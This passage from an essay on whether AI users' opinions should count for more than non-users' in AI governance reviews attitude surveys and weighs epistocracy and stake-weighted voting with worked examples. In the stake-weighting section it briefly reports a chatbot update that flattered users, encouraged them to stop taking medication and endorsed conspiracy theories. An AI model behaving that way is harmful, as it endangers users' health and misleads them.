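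Smaller experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot mostly teaches people about that chatbot. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) studied 220 people in April 2023, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete settings such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for AI's effect on society didn't change. In a later experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people rated chatbots almost identically after a series of friendly conversations with one (3.37) and after writing a journal instead (3.40).

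Even when using AI changes people's views, they haven't necessarily learned anything. In *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), people had three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it made them more accepting of AI, particularly when they explored it with some guidance and no practical purpose. They also picked up uncritical beliefs about what AI would be able to do. Someone who comes to favour light regulation because she now expects AI to solve most of society's problems isn't obviously a better judge of how to govern it.

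### Evidence since 2023

Most of this fieldwork is old for research on AI. In 2023, chatbots were much weaker and few people had used one for long. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), which summarises the British experiment, notes that workers may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

More recent figures fit that expectation. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group, an extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point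 increase in the expected chance of job loss.

Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. In support of this, more fearful users were more likely to use AI for technical work such as programming and mathematics, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. But a broad occupation contains many different jobs. Legal occupations include people who review contracts all day and people who argue in court. Those whose work is easiest to automate may both use AI more and have better reason to worry, which would produce the same pattern even if use taught them nothing.

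Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, used a December 2022 Pew survey to compare workers who used AI several times a day or more with similar workers who used it lightly. The heavy users were no more likely to expect AI to have a major effect on workers in general, but they were more likely to apply that expectation to themselves. Expecting a major effect on workers in general raised the probability of expecting one on oneself by about 40 percentage points among light users and about 50 among heavy users. Ford balanced the two groups on age, income, industry and other traits, but traits that Pew didn't measure could still explain the difference.

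These results complicate the idea that experience reassures people. So does *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed 114 people for over a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive attitudes towards it fell from 3.84 to 3.65. The study had no comparison group of non-users, so it is impossible to tell whether using AI caused the decline in positive attitudes.

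National trends are a weak test of whether using AI reassures people. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% of US adults in two years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI at 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Use could have reassured people without visibly changing that share. If starting to use chatbots made people 20 points less likely to be mainly concerned, 16% of adults becoming users would lower national concern by only 0.16 × 20 ≈ 3 points, and a run of bad news about AI could easily cancel that out.

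Using AI probably makes people think better of the tool they use, at least for a while, and long use may make them more nervous about their own jobs. The evidence that using AI changes people's views on regulation comes mainly from one experiment with people who had already signed up for ChatGPT. A good part of the gap between users' and non-users' views probably exists because people who choose to use AI already thought differently, though nobody has measured how much.

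### What daily users know

In the Rutgers survey, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, respondents judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. People who use AI daily got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

The figures for all adults include the daily users, who make up 27% of the total, so the contrast with everyone else is slightly larger than it looks. The average score of everyone else must have been about

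(48 − 0.27 × 49) / 0.73 ≈ 47.6%

By the same calculation, about 50% of them claimed to understand the basics. Daily users were therefore over 30 points more confident than other people, and between one and two points more accurate.

"Other people" includes occasional users, so non-users could have scored below that group's average. About 28% of adults had used none of the major AI tools. If occasional users had scored as well as daily users, the non-users' average would have been (48 − 0.72 × 49) / 0.28 ≈ 45%, four points below the daily users, or about half a question out of twelve. Rounding in the published percentages could raise the difference to seven points, which is still less than one question. The difference would be larger only if occasional users had outscored daily users.

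Nobody did well. Tossing a coin for each statement would give an average score of 50%, although a score of 48% would reflect some real knowledge if respondents could also answer "don't know". The survey was online, and its sample was not random. People who rarely go online are harder to reach this way and may know less about AI, so the true gap could be wider.

Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI appears to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. The same pattern could also arise because people who are confident about technology are probably quicker to take up AI. Either way, daily users' confidence is a poor guide to what they know.

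A simpler test with a similar result comes from YouGov, which found in April 2026 that 41% of daily AI users could correctly identify the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model), compared with 34% of the public. The gap between generations was much larger, with 60% of Gen Z and 18% of baby boomers getting it right. Since young people also use AI more, age could account for most of the daily users' small advantage.

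These tests may be unfair to users, because experience often gives people practical knowledge that they can't express as facts. A paralegal might know from long practice that a chatbot invents court cases, and what kinds of questions lead it to do so, but still do badly on a quiz about how the software works.

Practical knowledge of this kind matters most for rules about the product itself. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of American users felt they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 22% had felt manipulated. An official deciding whether chatbots may flatter people, or how clearly they must warn about mistakes, can learn a lot from these users. People who tried chatbots and gave them up could also be informative, although surveys now often count such people as non-users.

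Many other decisions require knowledge that people don't gain by using AI. A county deciding whether software may refuse applications for housing aid needs to know how often it would wrongly refuse people, who they would be and how long the mistakes would take to correct. Residents don't learn this by drafting emails with ChatGPT, but a caseworker who has never used a chatbot may know a good deal of it, as may a claimant who has spent months appealing against a refusal. Similarly, people who live beside a data centre know how loud it is at night whether or not they use the services it runs.

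People affected by AI don't necessarily understand it either. A rejected job applicant may not know whether software ranked her application, let alone whether a human recruiter would have treated her better. Being personally rejected by an algorithm also didn't change the Mechanical Turk workers' views on policy.

Job losses show how far personal experience can be from what a regulator needs to know. Although heavy users were more afraid for their jobs, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it. The heavy users may still prove right, since they have seen the software do parts of their work. But they can't tell from that whether their employer will cut jobs, and a government deciding how much to spend on retraining has to estimate how many employers will.

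### Users' interest in keeping access

Users also have something to lose from regulation. A freelance translator who takes on twice as many commissions by using AI would lose income if a new law restricted the tool. She may well judge accurately how it benefits her and still have a reason to play down its harm to others.

In the British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became more likely to think that people like them would benefit from AI and less likely to want limits on it. They may have learned something true about its benefits, or gained a stake in keeping it, or both. A survey of Danish firms points more clearly to self-interest. Firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely to oppose regulating it but also more likely to express concern about it. If experience had just taught them that AI was safe, they should have been less concerned. A more natural explanation is that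 they wanted to avoid the costs of compliance, though they might also have thought that regulation would not address their concerns.

The argument for discounting non-users' views depends on users being more accurate judges of what the rules should be, and users' personal stake in the outcome is a reason to doubt that they are. A stake doesn't disqualify anyone, since voters are free to consider their own interests. Non-users have interests too. For example, an illustrator whose clients have switched to AI-generated pictures has an obvious motive for wanting strict rules.

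### Whether knowledge should bring power

Even if users did know more about what governments have to decide, it would still be an open question whether their views should count for more. Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, makes the best-known recent case for giving knowledgeable people more say in *Against Democracy* (2016). He defends epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on political knowledge. An epistocracy might require voters to pass a basic exam, give extra votes to people who know more, or let a council of well-informed citizens veto laws.

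Brennan compares voters with jurors. Suppose the jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence, or can't understand it, and convict the defendant. Most people would think the jurors had wronged him, even if he was guilty, because they had power over his freedom and used it incompetently. Voters have power over one another too, since elections help determine taxes, wars and prison sentences. Brennan infers that citizens have a right not to live under decisions made by incompetent people.

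Applied to AI, this argument would support Premise 1. If residents who don't understand the county's software vote to adopt it, a claimant who loses her home because of the software's mistakes could complain much as the defendant could. A patient whose cancer is found late because ill-informed voters banned a useful tool could make the same complaint.

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, objected to this kind of reasoning in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that politics has better and worse answers and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know much better than her neighbour what he ought to eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet. Estlund thinks one person can have authority over others only if there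 is a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are.

Brennan replies that he is claiming only that incompetence disqualifies people from exercising power over others, so he doesn't need to infer that expertise entitles anyone to it. A juror who slept through the trial can accept that she shouldn't decide the defendant's fate without accepting that the other jurors are her superiors.

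The reply is good as far as it goes, but it makes the case against non-users harder to prove. Non-users now have to fall below a minimum standard that users meet, not just know less than users on average. If a score of 45% on the Rutgers test is too low for someone to have a say about AI, it is hard to see why 49% would be high enough.

Someone who accepts Brennan's argument that knowledge should bring power would therefore have reason to test knowledge directly. AI use is a poor substitute for such a test, which would probably exclude many daily users and might well admit a lawyer who dislikes chatbots but has read every page of the county's software contract.

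Brennan's reply is strongest against the views of people who have heard nothing about chatbots, perhaps about a quarter of American non-users. They don't know enough to judge a detailed rule about how chatbots should handle medical questions. But they can have a sensible opinion on whether a human should decide their application for housing aid without having heard of ChatGPT.

Estlund also raises what is now known as the demographic objection. Any test of competence is likely to favour some social groups, and those groups may share biases that do more harm than their extra knowledge does good. Counting only the views of AI users would favour the well-off. In the Census Bureau figures from USAFacts, household use of AI was 40.2% where incomes were under $25,000 and 76.7% where they were at least $150,000.

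A direct test of knowledge would reduce this problem but not remove it. Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that in late 2024, people with higher incomes and more education knew more about AI and were more likely to use and trust it. Voters chosen for their knowledge of AI would probably be richer and more trusting of AI than the public as a whole.

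Brennan answers that voters mostly support what they think is good for the country, not just for themselves, and that a vote does little for disadvantaged people if they don't know which policies would help them. This is reasonable where informed voters can find out how a policy affects everyone else. It is weaker for housing software, because the people affected by its mistakes hold much of the relevant information. If those people have less say, politicians have less reason to ask them what went wrong.

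Officials can learn from people who use AI without giving their opinions extra weight. A school board, for example, could ask parents and teachers who have tried marking software to describe its errors, publish their answers, and then hold a vote in which everyone counts equally. The users' experience would inform the decision, but other parents could still conclude that they don't want software to mark their children's essays at all.

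### Estimating what an informed public would want

Brennan also discusses a form of epistocracy in which all citizens state their preferences and take a test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the public would want if everyone were fully informed. Political scientists have made such estimates for decades. Scott Althaus, for example, used them in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) to study how unequal knowledge affects American opinion polls.

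A simple version starts with a model of how each person's support for a policy depends on what they know and who they are:

support = a + b × knowledge + c × background + d × (knowledge × background)

Background stands for things like age, income and education. The last term allows knowledge to affect people from different backgrounds differently. The statistician uses survey answers to estimate a, b, c and d, then recalculates everyone's support with knowledge set to the highest score and background unchanged, and averages the results. A poorly informed farmer on a low income therefore gets the predicted opinion of well-informed farmers on low incomes, not that of well-informed people in general. In principle, this partly answers the demographic objection.

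Selection effects would bias the result if the method were applied to AI with use in place of knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Ignoring differences in background, the method would predict that 63% of non-users would think so if they became heavy users. That would be correct only if heavy use caused the whole 8-point gap. If the gap were entirely due to selection, 71% of the non-users would still think the government had done too little after becoming heavy users, and the estimate would have replaced their opinions with those of people who liked AI more to begin with.

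The clearest problem with replacing non-users' views with those of similar people who use AI is that some non-users have tried AI and rejected it. A retired teacher might use a chatbot for a month, catch it inventing references and give it up. The method would treat her as uninformed and replace her view with that of retired teachers who still use AI every day. But those teachers are the ones who never noticed the invented references or didn't mind them. Statistical controls for age, income and education wouldn't help, because she may match the other teachers on all three.

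Measuring knowledge directly would avoid treating people who never use AI as ignorant. Selection could still distort the estimate, since people who learn a lot about AI may differ from others in ways that a survey doesn't record. In the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Estimating opinion as if everyone had the maximum knowledge would therefore probably raise support for regulation, whereas doing the same with use would lower it. A government that discounted non-users in the hope of following informed opinion could end up further from it.

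Researchers can avoid selection effects by giving information to people at random, but they still have to choose which information to give. The Mechanical Turk workers became more supportive of algorithms after reading favourable comments and less supportive after reading unfavourable ones. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial, includes views on AI regulation among its outcomes and should give better evidence on how instruction and information affect them.

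An estimate of informed opinion still depends on which facts people receive. People given only true statements about medical breakthroughs could form different opinions from people given only true statements about wrongful benefit refusals. Organizers of citizens' assemblies face the same problem when they choose what to teach members, but members can at least question the experts and ask for missing information.

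## Whether being affected by AI earns non-users a say

Being affected by a decision may be a reason to have a say in it, even for people who know little about the subject. A tenant whose landlord wants to demolish her building would expect a hearing because she lives there, even if she knew nothing about construction. Non-users can make a similar claim about AI, since software may rank their job applications and a data centre may open near their homes.

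### Affected by a decision, or bound by it

Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who should have a say. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives a standard version of the all-affected principle, under which someone should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it.

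The principles conflict when a rule binds some people and affects others. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin gives the example of a government fishing quota that binds only the country's own crews but also affects foreign crews.

Many AI laws bind only AI companies. For example, a law might require them to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those bound by a rule. If it applies to one rule at a time, only AI companies should have a say in the testing law, and everyone else should be excluded whether or not they use AI, which hardly anyone would call democratic.

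*How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) discusses a more plausible reading, by the philosopher Nancy Fraser. For Fraser, people are subject to a structure of governance as a whole, which sets the ground rules for how they deal with one another. Non-users live under the same government as users, so they are equally entitled to a say in its AI laws. They would have no such claim over a chatbot's terms of service, which they never accepted.

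Koenig-Archibugi doubts that the all-subjected principle is any easier to apply than the all-affected one. If being subject to a state means having a duty to obey its laws, the principle leaves out people whom the state coerces without expecting obedience. If it means being open to coercion, the power to coerce people is often hard to distinguish from the power to affect their interests in other ways. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one. That seems right for AI, since a law that binds people will nearly always affect them too.

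### How AI reaches people who do not use it

AI affects people most directly through decisions about individuals. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Right to AI", mentions credit approval, job screening and welfare. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a review of AI use across 142 US federal departments and agencies, with a case study of the Social Security Administration, which handles pensions and disability benefits.

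People can also lose work to AI without using it. A publisher that generates its own pictures, for example, stops paying an illustrator. Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect on job postings or layoffs, so for most workers this is still a risk rather than a loss. But the risk of losing work also affects people's interests, for example by making it harder to get a mortgage.

Faked images need even less involvement from the victim. Someone can use AI to turn a photograph of a classmate into a sexual image. Other fakes harm people who don't appear in them, such as a grandmother who sends money after hearing an imitation of her grandson's voice.

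Companies also train AI on what people have written and posted. Mushkani and colleagues worry that companies will sell back public knowledge without returning anything to the communities that produced it. The effect on non-users varies. A novelist may have to compete with imitations of her style. Someone who reviewed a few restaurants online in 2009 probably won't notice any loss, but may still object to not having been asked.

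Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Their neighbours may have to live with the noise, and people further away may help pay for new power lines. The same people may gain from the taxes that a data centre pays.

Non-users can also be affected by AI's benefits. A patient who never uses AI herself may recover because it helped a laboratory find her drug or a hospital spot her tumour. Most non-users in the Annenberg survey didn't expect AI to be good for medical research, but they could still benefit from it. A non-user with a rare disease may have more to lose from a rule that slows medical AI than a healthy person who uses a chatbot every day. Being affected therefore gives non-users a claim to a say in AI governance, but it doesn't determine which side they should take.

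| Decision | Does it affect a non-user? | Does it bind her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agency lets software refuse benefit claims | Yes, if she may need to claim | Yes, unless she wins an appeal |
| An employer ranks applications with AI | Yes, if she applies | No, though employment law covers her |
| A legislature bans sexual deepfakes | Yes, as a possible victim | Yes, like everyone else |
| A legislature lets companies train AI on published writing | Yes, if she has published anything | Yes, because she can't forbid it |
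| A county approves a data centre | Yes, if she lives nearby or shares its power grid | No, the permit binds the company |
| A regulator delays a medical AI tool | Yes, as a possible patient | No, the rule binds makers and hospitals |

### Whether the principle includes almost everyone

Under the all-affected principle, who should vote can depend on the result, which officials don't know when they send out the ballots. Suppose the county that is considering software for housing aid asks only the people affected by the decision to vote. If the plan passes, it affects claimants, so they should have voted. If it fails, claimants carry on as before, so the decision didn't affect them and they shouldn't have voted.

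Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. It also has to cover anyone whom the options left off the ballot might affect, because somebody chooses which options to put to the vote. The county might have considered hiring more caseworkers or abolishing housing aid, and those options would affect other people. According to Koenig-Archibugi, Goodin accepts that in principle this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

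Fraser considers this absurd enough to reject the all-affected principle. Goodin would limit the principle to people whom a decision would probably affect, though he admits that this would still be a very large group. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, he suggests either a limited world government that hears appeals from people harmed by states in which they can't vote, or international law that makes those states compensate them.

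Koenig-Archibugi replies that earlier decisions usually narrow later ones. Once a state has restricted data centres to industrial land, and the power company has said that only two sites have enough capacity, a county's choice between them will mainly affect people nearby. Most other people no longer need a say at that stage, but they should have had one when the state wrote its restrictions. He applies this approach to child labour policy, from how international bodies defined the problem to how one project was run in villages in northern India.

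This reply makes the principle usable, but it also shows how a say can come too late. A county might sign a ten-year contract for the software and only then invite claimants to comment on the wording of its refusal letters. The county would already have made most of its decisions about the software, so the claimants would have a say only in the few that remained.

The objection that this principle includes almost everyone is a weak argument against including non-users, since they would be included too. It is harder to decide whether to include people abroad, such as a translator in Lisbon who loses work to a model built under Californian law. The objection does show that being affected can't by itself justify giving non-users more say than users, who are also affected.

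### Rejected suitors and other people's decisions

The philosopher Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision doesn't give anyone a right to a say in it. He imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will matter greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, the musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra stood to lose good jobs when the conductor considered retiring, but they had no right to a say in whether he stayed. Nor do people who come to depend on a bus you lent them for a year get a vote on whether you can have it back.

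In each case, somebody already has the right to decide. Nozick allows that this person may need to consider how the decision affects others. But once we set aside decisions that belong to particular people, and acts that violate rights, such as theft and assault, he doubts that enough decisions remain to justify a larger state in which everyone has a say.

Nozick's argument applies fairly well to the illustrator. Her client decided to stop buying her pictures, much as Toscanini might have decided to stop conducting, and it would be strange to give her a vote on the client's purchases. She could still have a vote on copyright law or unemployment insurance, because those are public decisions.

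Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that the suitors aren't a counterexample to the all-affected principle. That principle identifies who should vote on matters that a community ought to settle by voting, and other principles determine which matters those are. A right to privacy or to control one's own life can rule out a vote on whom someone marries, and then the all-affected principle doesn't apply to the suitors.

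Nozick's argument also works only where people agree about who has the right to decide, and AI governance often has to settle who has it. On his view, a company that trains on novelists' books without asking wrongs them if they have a right to refuse, but the decision is the company's if they don't. His argument doesn't establish whether they have that right. Nozick would reply that rights come from how people acquired their property, not from legislation, but it is far from clear what that implies about software that learns statistical patterns from a million books.

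Public benefits are an even harder case for Nozick, because a county acts on behalf of the public, including claimants, unlike a private owner lending out a bus. He would object to the county taxing people to fund housing aid at all. Anyone who accepts such taxes needs a different reason to exclude claimants from decisions about how the aid is provided.

### Influence in proportion to stake

Even if non-users should have a say, it doesn't follow that everyone should have an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, including her health, freedom, relationships and money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give her a stake in it.

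Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, and that this principle explains much of what democracies already do. Towns run their own parks because the residents have the most at stake. Individuals choose their own religion because nobody else has a comparable stake in it. Equal votes make sense in national elections, where everyone's stakes are roughly similar. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal power is disrespectful because it lets people who hardly care overrule those whose lives depend on the result.

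They also prove a small theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests do under option x, and I(y) how well they do under option y. Her vote then has the weight

w = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, x wins when the people who gain from it have more total weight than the people who lose. Because the weights are the sizes of the gains and losses, this happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over the whole population is larger than the sum of f(I(y)). The vote therefore selects whichever option is better overall, by the standard that f expresses.

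For example, if f is the natural logarithm, a poor claimant whose position would rise from 10 to 11 gets a weight of ln 11 − ln 10 ≈ 0.095. A comfortable resident whose position would rise from 100 to 105 gains five times as much but gets a weight of only about 0.049.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when people's stakes are known, because stakes measure how much people have to gain or lose, not which option they favour. For example, county officials may know that claimants depend heavily on housing aid but not whether they would prefer a fast decision by software or a slow one by a caseworker.

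Brighouse and Fleurbaey, like Estlund, don't think that knowing more entitles anyone to power over others, so their scheme gives experts no extra votes. Experts can still gain influence legitimately by persuading voters with good reasons.

Angell and Huseby also favour weighting votes by stake but would leave out the priority for the worst off. They argue that people disagree about what justice requires, and that a voting system shouldn't settle that disagreement before anyone has voted. This is a serious objection. They also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give two equally well-off people equal stakes even if a decision hugely affected one and barely affected the other. That doesn't fit Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, which gives a small weight to anyone who barely gains or loses, however rich or poor.

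### Three decisions in one town

In Angell and Huseby's version, a person's share of influence is her stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. For example, a town of 400 adult non-users and 600 adult users might face three decisions. Stakes run from 0 to 10, and all the numbers are invented.

One decision is where to put a data centre. The 100 people living beside the proposed site have a stake of 10 each, and everyone else has a stake of 1 because the data centre affects their taxes and electricity bills. Forty of the neighbours are non-users, the same proportion as in the town.

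Another is the default tone of a chatbot, which could be flattering or blunt. Each user has a stake of 2. Most non-users have none, but 50 of them live with someone who relies on the chatbot and have a stake of 1, because a change in how it behaves can affect a whole household. For example, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later.

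Finally, the town has to decide whether an algorithm should award benefits. The 150 people who depend on the benefits have a stake of 10 each. Of these, 100 are non-users, since non-use is more common among people on low incomes. Everyone else has a stake of 1 as a taxpayer.

| Decision | Non-users' total stake | Users' total stake | Non-users' share of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siting a data centre | 40 × 10 + 360 × 1 = 760 | 60 × 10 + 540 × 1 = 1,140 | 40% |
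| Setting a chatbot's default tone | 50 × 1 = 50 | 600 × 2 = 1,200 | 4% |
| Using an algorithm to award benefits | 100 × 10 + 300 × 1 = 1,300 | 50 × 10 + 550 × 1 = 1,050 | 55% |

With equal votes, non-users would have 40% of the influence over each of the three decisions. Weighting votes by stake would keep their share at 40% for the data centre, reduce it to almost nothing for the chatbot and give them a majority on benefits. The data centre figure also depends on the site. If the data centre were next to a retirement complex and 80 of the 100 neighbours were non-users, their share would be 59%.

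It might be tempting to skip the measurement and simply give non-users more votes on benefits, because on average they have more at stake. Their average stake in that decision is 3.25, compared with 1.75 for users. But suppose the town gave every non-user 3.25 votes and every user 1.75. The 150 claimants would have

(100 × 3.25 + 50 × 1.75) / 2,350 ≈ 18%

of the influence. They would have 15% with equal votes and 64% if the town weighted votes by each person's actual stake. Using non-use as a substitute for stake would therefore do very little for claimants. Most of the extra votes would go to non-users who have never claimed anything, while the 50 claimants who use chatbots would end up with less influence than under equal voting.

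The weights could change the result. If every claimant opposed the algorithm and everyone else supported it, it would pass by 850 to 150 with equal votes and fail by 1,500 to 850 with weighted ones. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that equal voting sometimes produces a result similar to weighted voting, because people with little at stake tend not to vote. But in this case, even if every claimant voted, they would win only if fewer than 18% of the other residents did.

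### The case for equal votes

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends equal votes in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what is good for them and others, and they tend to misjudge other people's interests in ways that suit their own. If some citizens could decide how much everyone else's interests count, the others would have good reason to suspect that theirs had come second. Equal votes let everyone, including those on the losing side, see that they are being treated as equals.

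Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that Christiano's starting point, equal consideration of interests, supports their principle better than his. If a claimant who could lose her home and a neighbour who would save a little tax each get one vote, their interests haven't received equal consideration. Christiano connects equal votes with communities whose members have roughly equal stakes in their shared life. He and his critics therefore disagree less about voting for a national parliament than about voting in a single referendum on benefits software.

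Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, justifies democracy by relationships between people rather than by their interests. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he argues that democracy matters because it helps citizens avoid being one another's social inferiors. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence decisions, nobody has to see a neighbour as ranking above them in deciding how they will live. A resident with one vote might reasonably resent living beside someone with ten, even if a committee had carefully calculated the number.

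A supporter of stake-weighting could say that no one would be superior for long, because the person with ten votes on the data centre might have one on schools. This would work well if different people had high stakes in different decisions. But some people have a lot at stake in nearly everything their local government does, often because they are poor or ill. Kolodny's concern about hierarchy would then apply, although it would be unusual for a hierarchy to favour poor people.

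Goodin defends equal votes on more practical grounds. Citizens mostly elect representatives, who decide on a wide range of matters. One voter has more at stake in schools and another in farming, so these differences should roughly cancel out over many decisions.

In the invented town, non-users have 2,110 of the 5,500 points across all three decisions, or 38%, close to their 40% share of the population. A council that dealt with all three could give everyone one vote without being very unfair to either group. Stakes vary far more between individuals than between the two groups. A non-user with no personal connection to any of the decisions has a total stake of 2 points, while a user who claims benefits and lives beside the data centre has 22. Three decisions aren't enough to even out these differences, though a few hundred might be.

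Goodin warns that this defence may fail for bodies with a single purpose, such as a school board or a water board. An agency that regulated only AI could have the same problem, and so could a company that consulted the public only about its chatbot. A parliament can therefore justify giving users and non-users equal weight more easily than a specialised AI body can.

### Who would measure the stakes

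Goodin expects that if officials simply asked people how much they had at stake, they would exaggerate to get more votes. A freelance translator could sincerely say that her whole career depended on cheap access to AI, and a competitor who refuses to use it could just as sincerely say that his depended on banning it.

Officials could make the estimates themselves, but they often have an interest in the result. A county that wants to save money on caseworkers would be estimating how much claimants would lose if those caseworkers were replaced. Small differences in its estimates could decide the vote. The invented town votes the algorithm down when other taxpayers have a stake of 1, but it would approve the algorithm by 1,700 to 1,500 if officials raised that stake to 2, and nobody could show which number was right.

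Another reason for caution is that earlier electoral systems denied the vote to people without property, partly on the grounds that only taxpayers had a stake in politics, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge. An investor in a data centre could make a similar argument today. Angell and Huseby accept that wealth would sometimes bring more votes under their scheme, but they don't expect the rich to dominate, because a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest and because autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They also note that collecting the necessary information might intrude too much on people's privacy. Someone whose stake depended on her illness or debts would have to reveal them to get her full vote.

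Goodin and the political theorist Ana Tanasoca propose a system that avoids official estimates by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. In the town, a non-user could use none of her points on the chatbot and keep them for the decision about benefits. Angell and Huseby object that this is unfair to people affected by many decisions at once. A claimant who lives beside the data centre and loses sleep because of it would have to split her points between the data centre and benefits, while a claimant on the other side of town could use all of hers on benefits.

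These problems are serious for unequal votes but less so for other ways of responding to people's stakes. Koenig-Archibugi leaves open whether having a say means voting, choosing representatives, holding officials to account or putting arguments to them. A planning office can write to everyone within half a mile of a proposed data centre without measuring each person's stake. A benefits agency can test its letters with claimants and answer their objections before it buys the software. If either body mistakenly includes a few people with little at stake, it wastes some of their time but doesn't give them power over anyone.

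For some decisions, measuring people's stakes may hardly matter. If a government is deciding whether to permit an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic, everyone has a great deal at stake. Weighting votes by stake would therefore give users and non-users nearly equal votes, which Christiano and Kolodny would also recommend.

### The same ideas in writing about AI

Recent work on AI governance often relies on the idea that those affected should have a say. Mushkani and colleagues extend their "Right to AI" to every person and community that AI systems affect, which includes non-users. They want people to be able to complain about errors, and also to help set the aims of AI systems and decide how much risk is acceptable, through institutions such as local AI councils and public audits. At the lowest of their four levels of public involvement, companies treat people as consumers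 who can fill in an optional survey or feedback form, and someone who isn't a customer would have even less influence.

Abiri's argument is closer to the all-subjected principle. He treats AI as a form of government because it filters applicants, processes claims and determines what people see. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to this power that it is rightful, so accurate software isn't enough to make it legitimate. He recommends that institutions people already recognise write the rules and explain them in familiar terms, and that anyone be able to get an impartial review of a decision. People who never use AI could benefit from all of these measures.

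His definition is awkward for non-users because it concerns what people believe, and people can't object to software they have never heard of. A benefits agency that uses software to read claimants' forms might keep its reputation for years because claimants assume a caseworker reads them. Abiri does count secrecy as a defect, because it prevents people from judging whether they are governed rightfully. But a survey showing that claimants accept the agency's decisions would be weak evidence of legitimacy unless they knew how the agency made them.

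Dai and colleagues propose systems through which members of the public can report problems with an AI product, so that patterns emerge that no single report would reveal. Whoever runs such a system has to define its "affected population". Dai and colleagues suggest that this could include loan applicants, patients, and the loved ones of people who use ChatGPT. But in their worked example of a reporting system for ChatGPT, the affected population is "All users of the ChatGPT product", and each report includes a chat transcript. A woman who doesn't use ChatGPT but whose husband stopped taking his medication on its advice would be outside that definition, and she might not have a transcript to send.

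## Whether non-users' views on what others may do should count

Non-users can have a claim to a say because AI affects them, but they also have opinions about uses of AI that don't affect them or anyone they know. Suppose a retired man wants his state to ban AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, for all adults. Nobody he knows uses one, but he thinks it is a bad way to live. Stake-weighting would give him almost no say, however strongly he felt. In a referendum, his vote would count as much as that of a widow who talks to her AI companion every evening.

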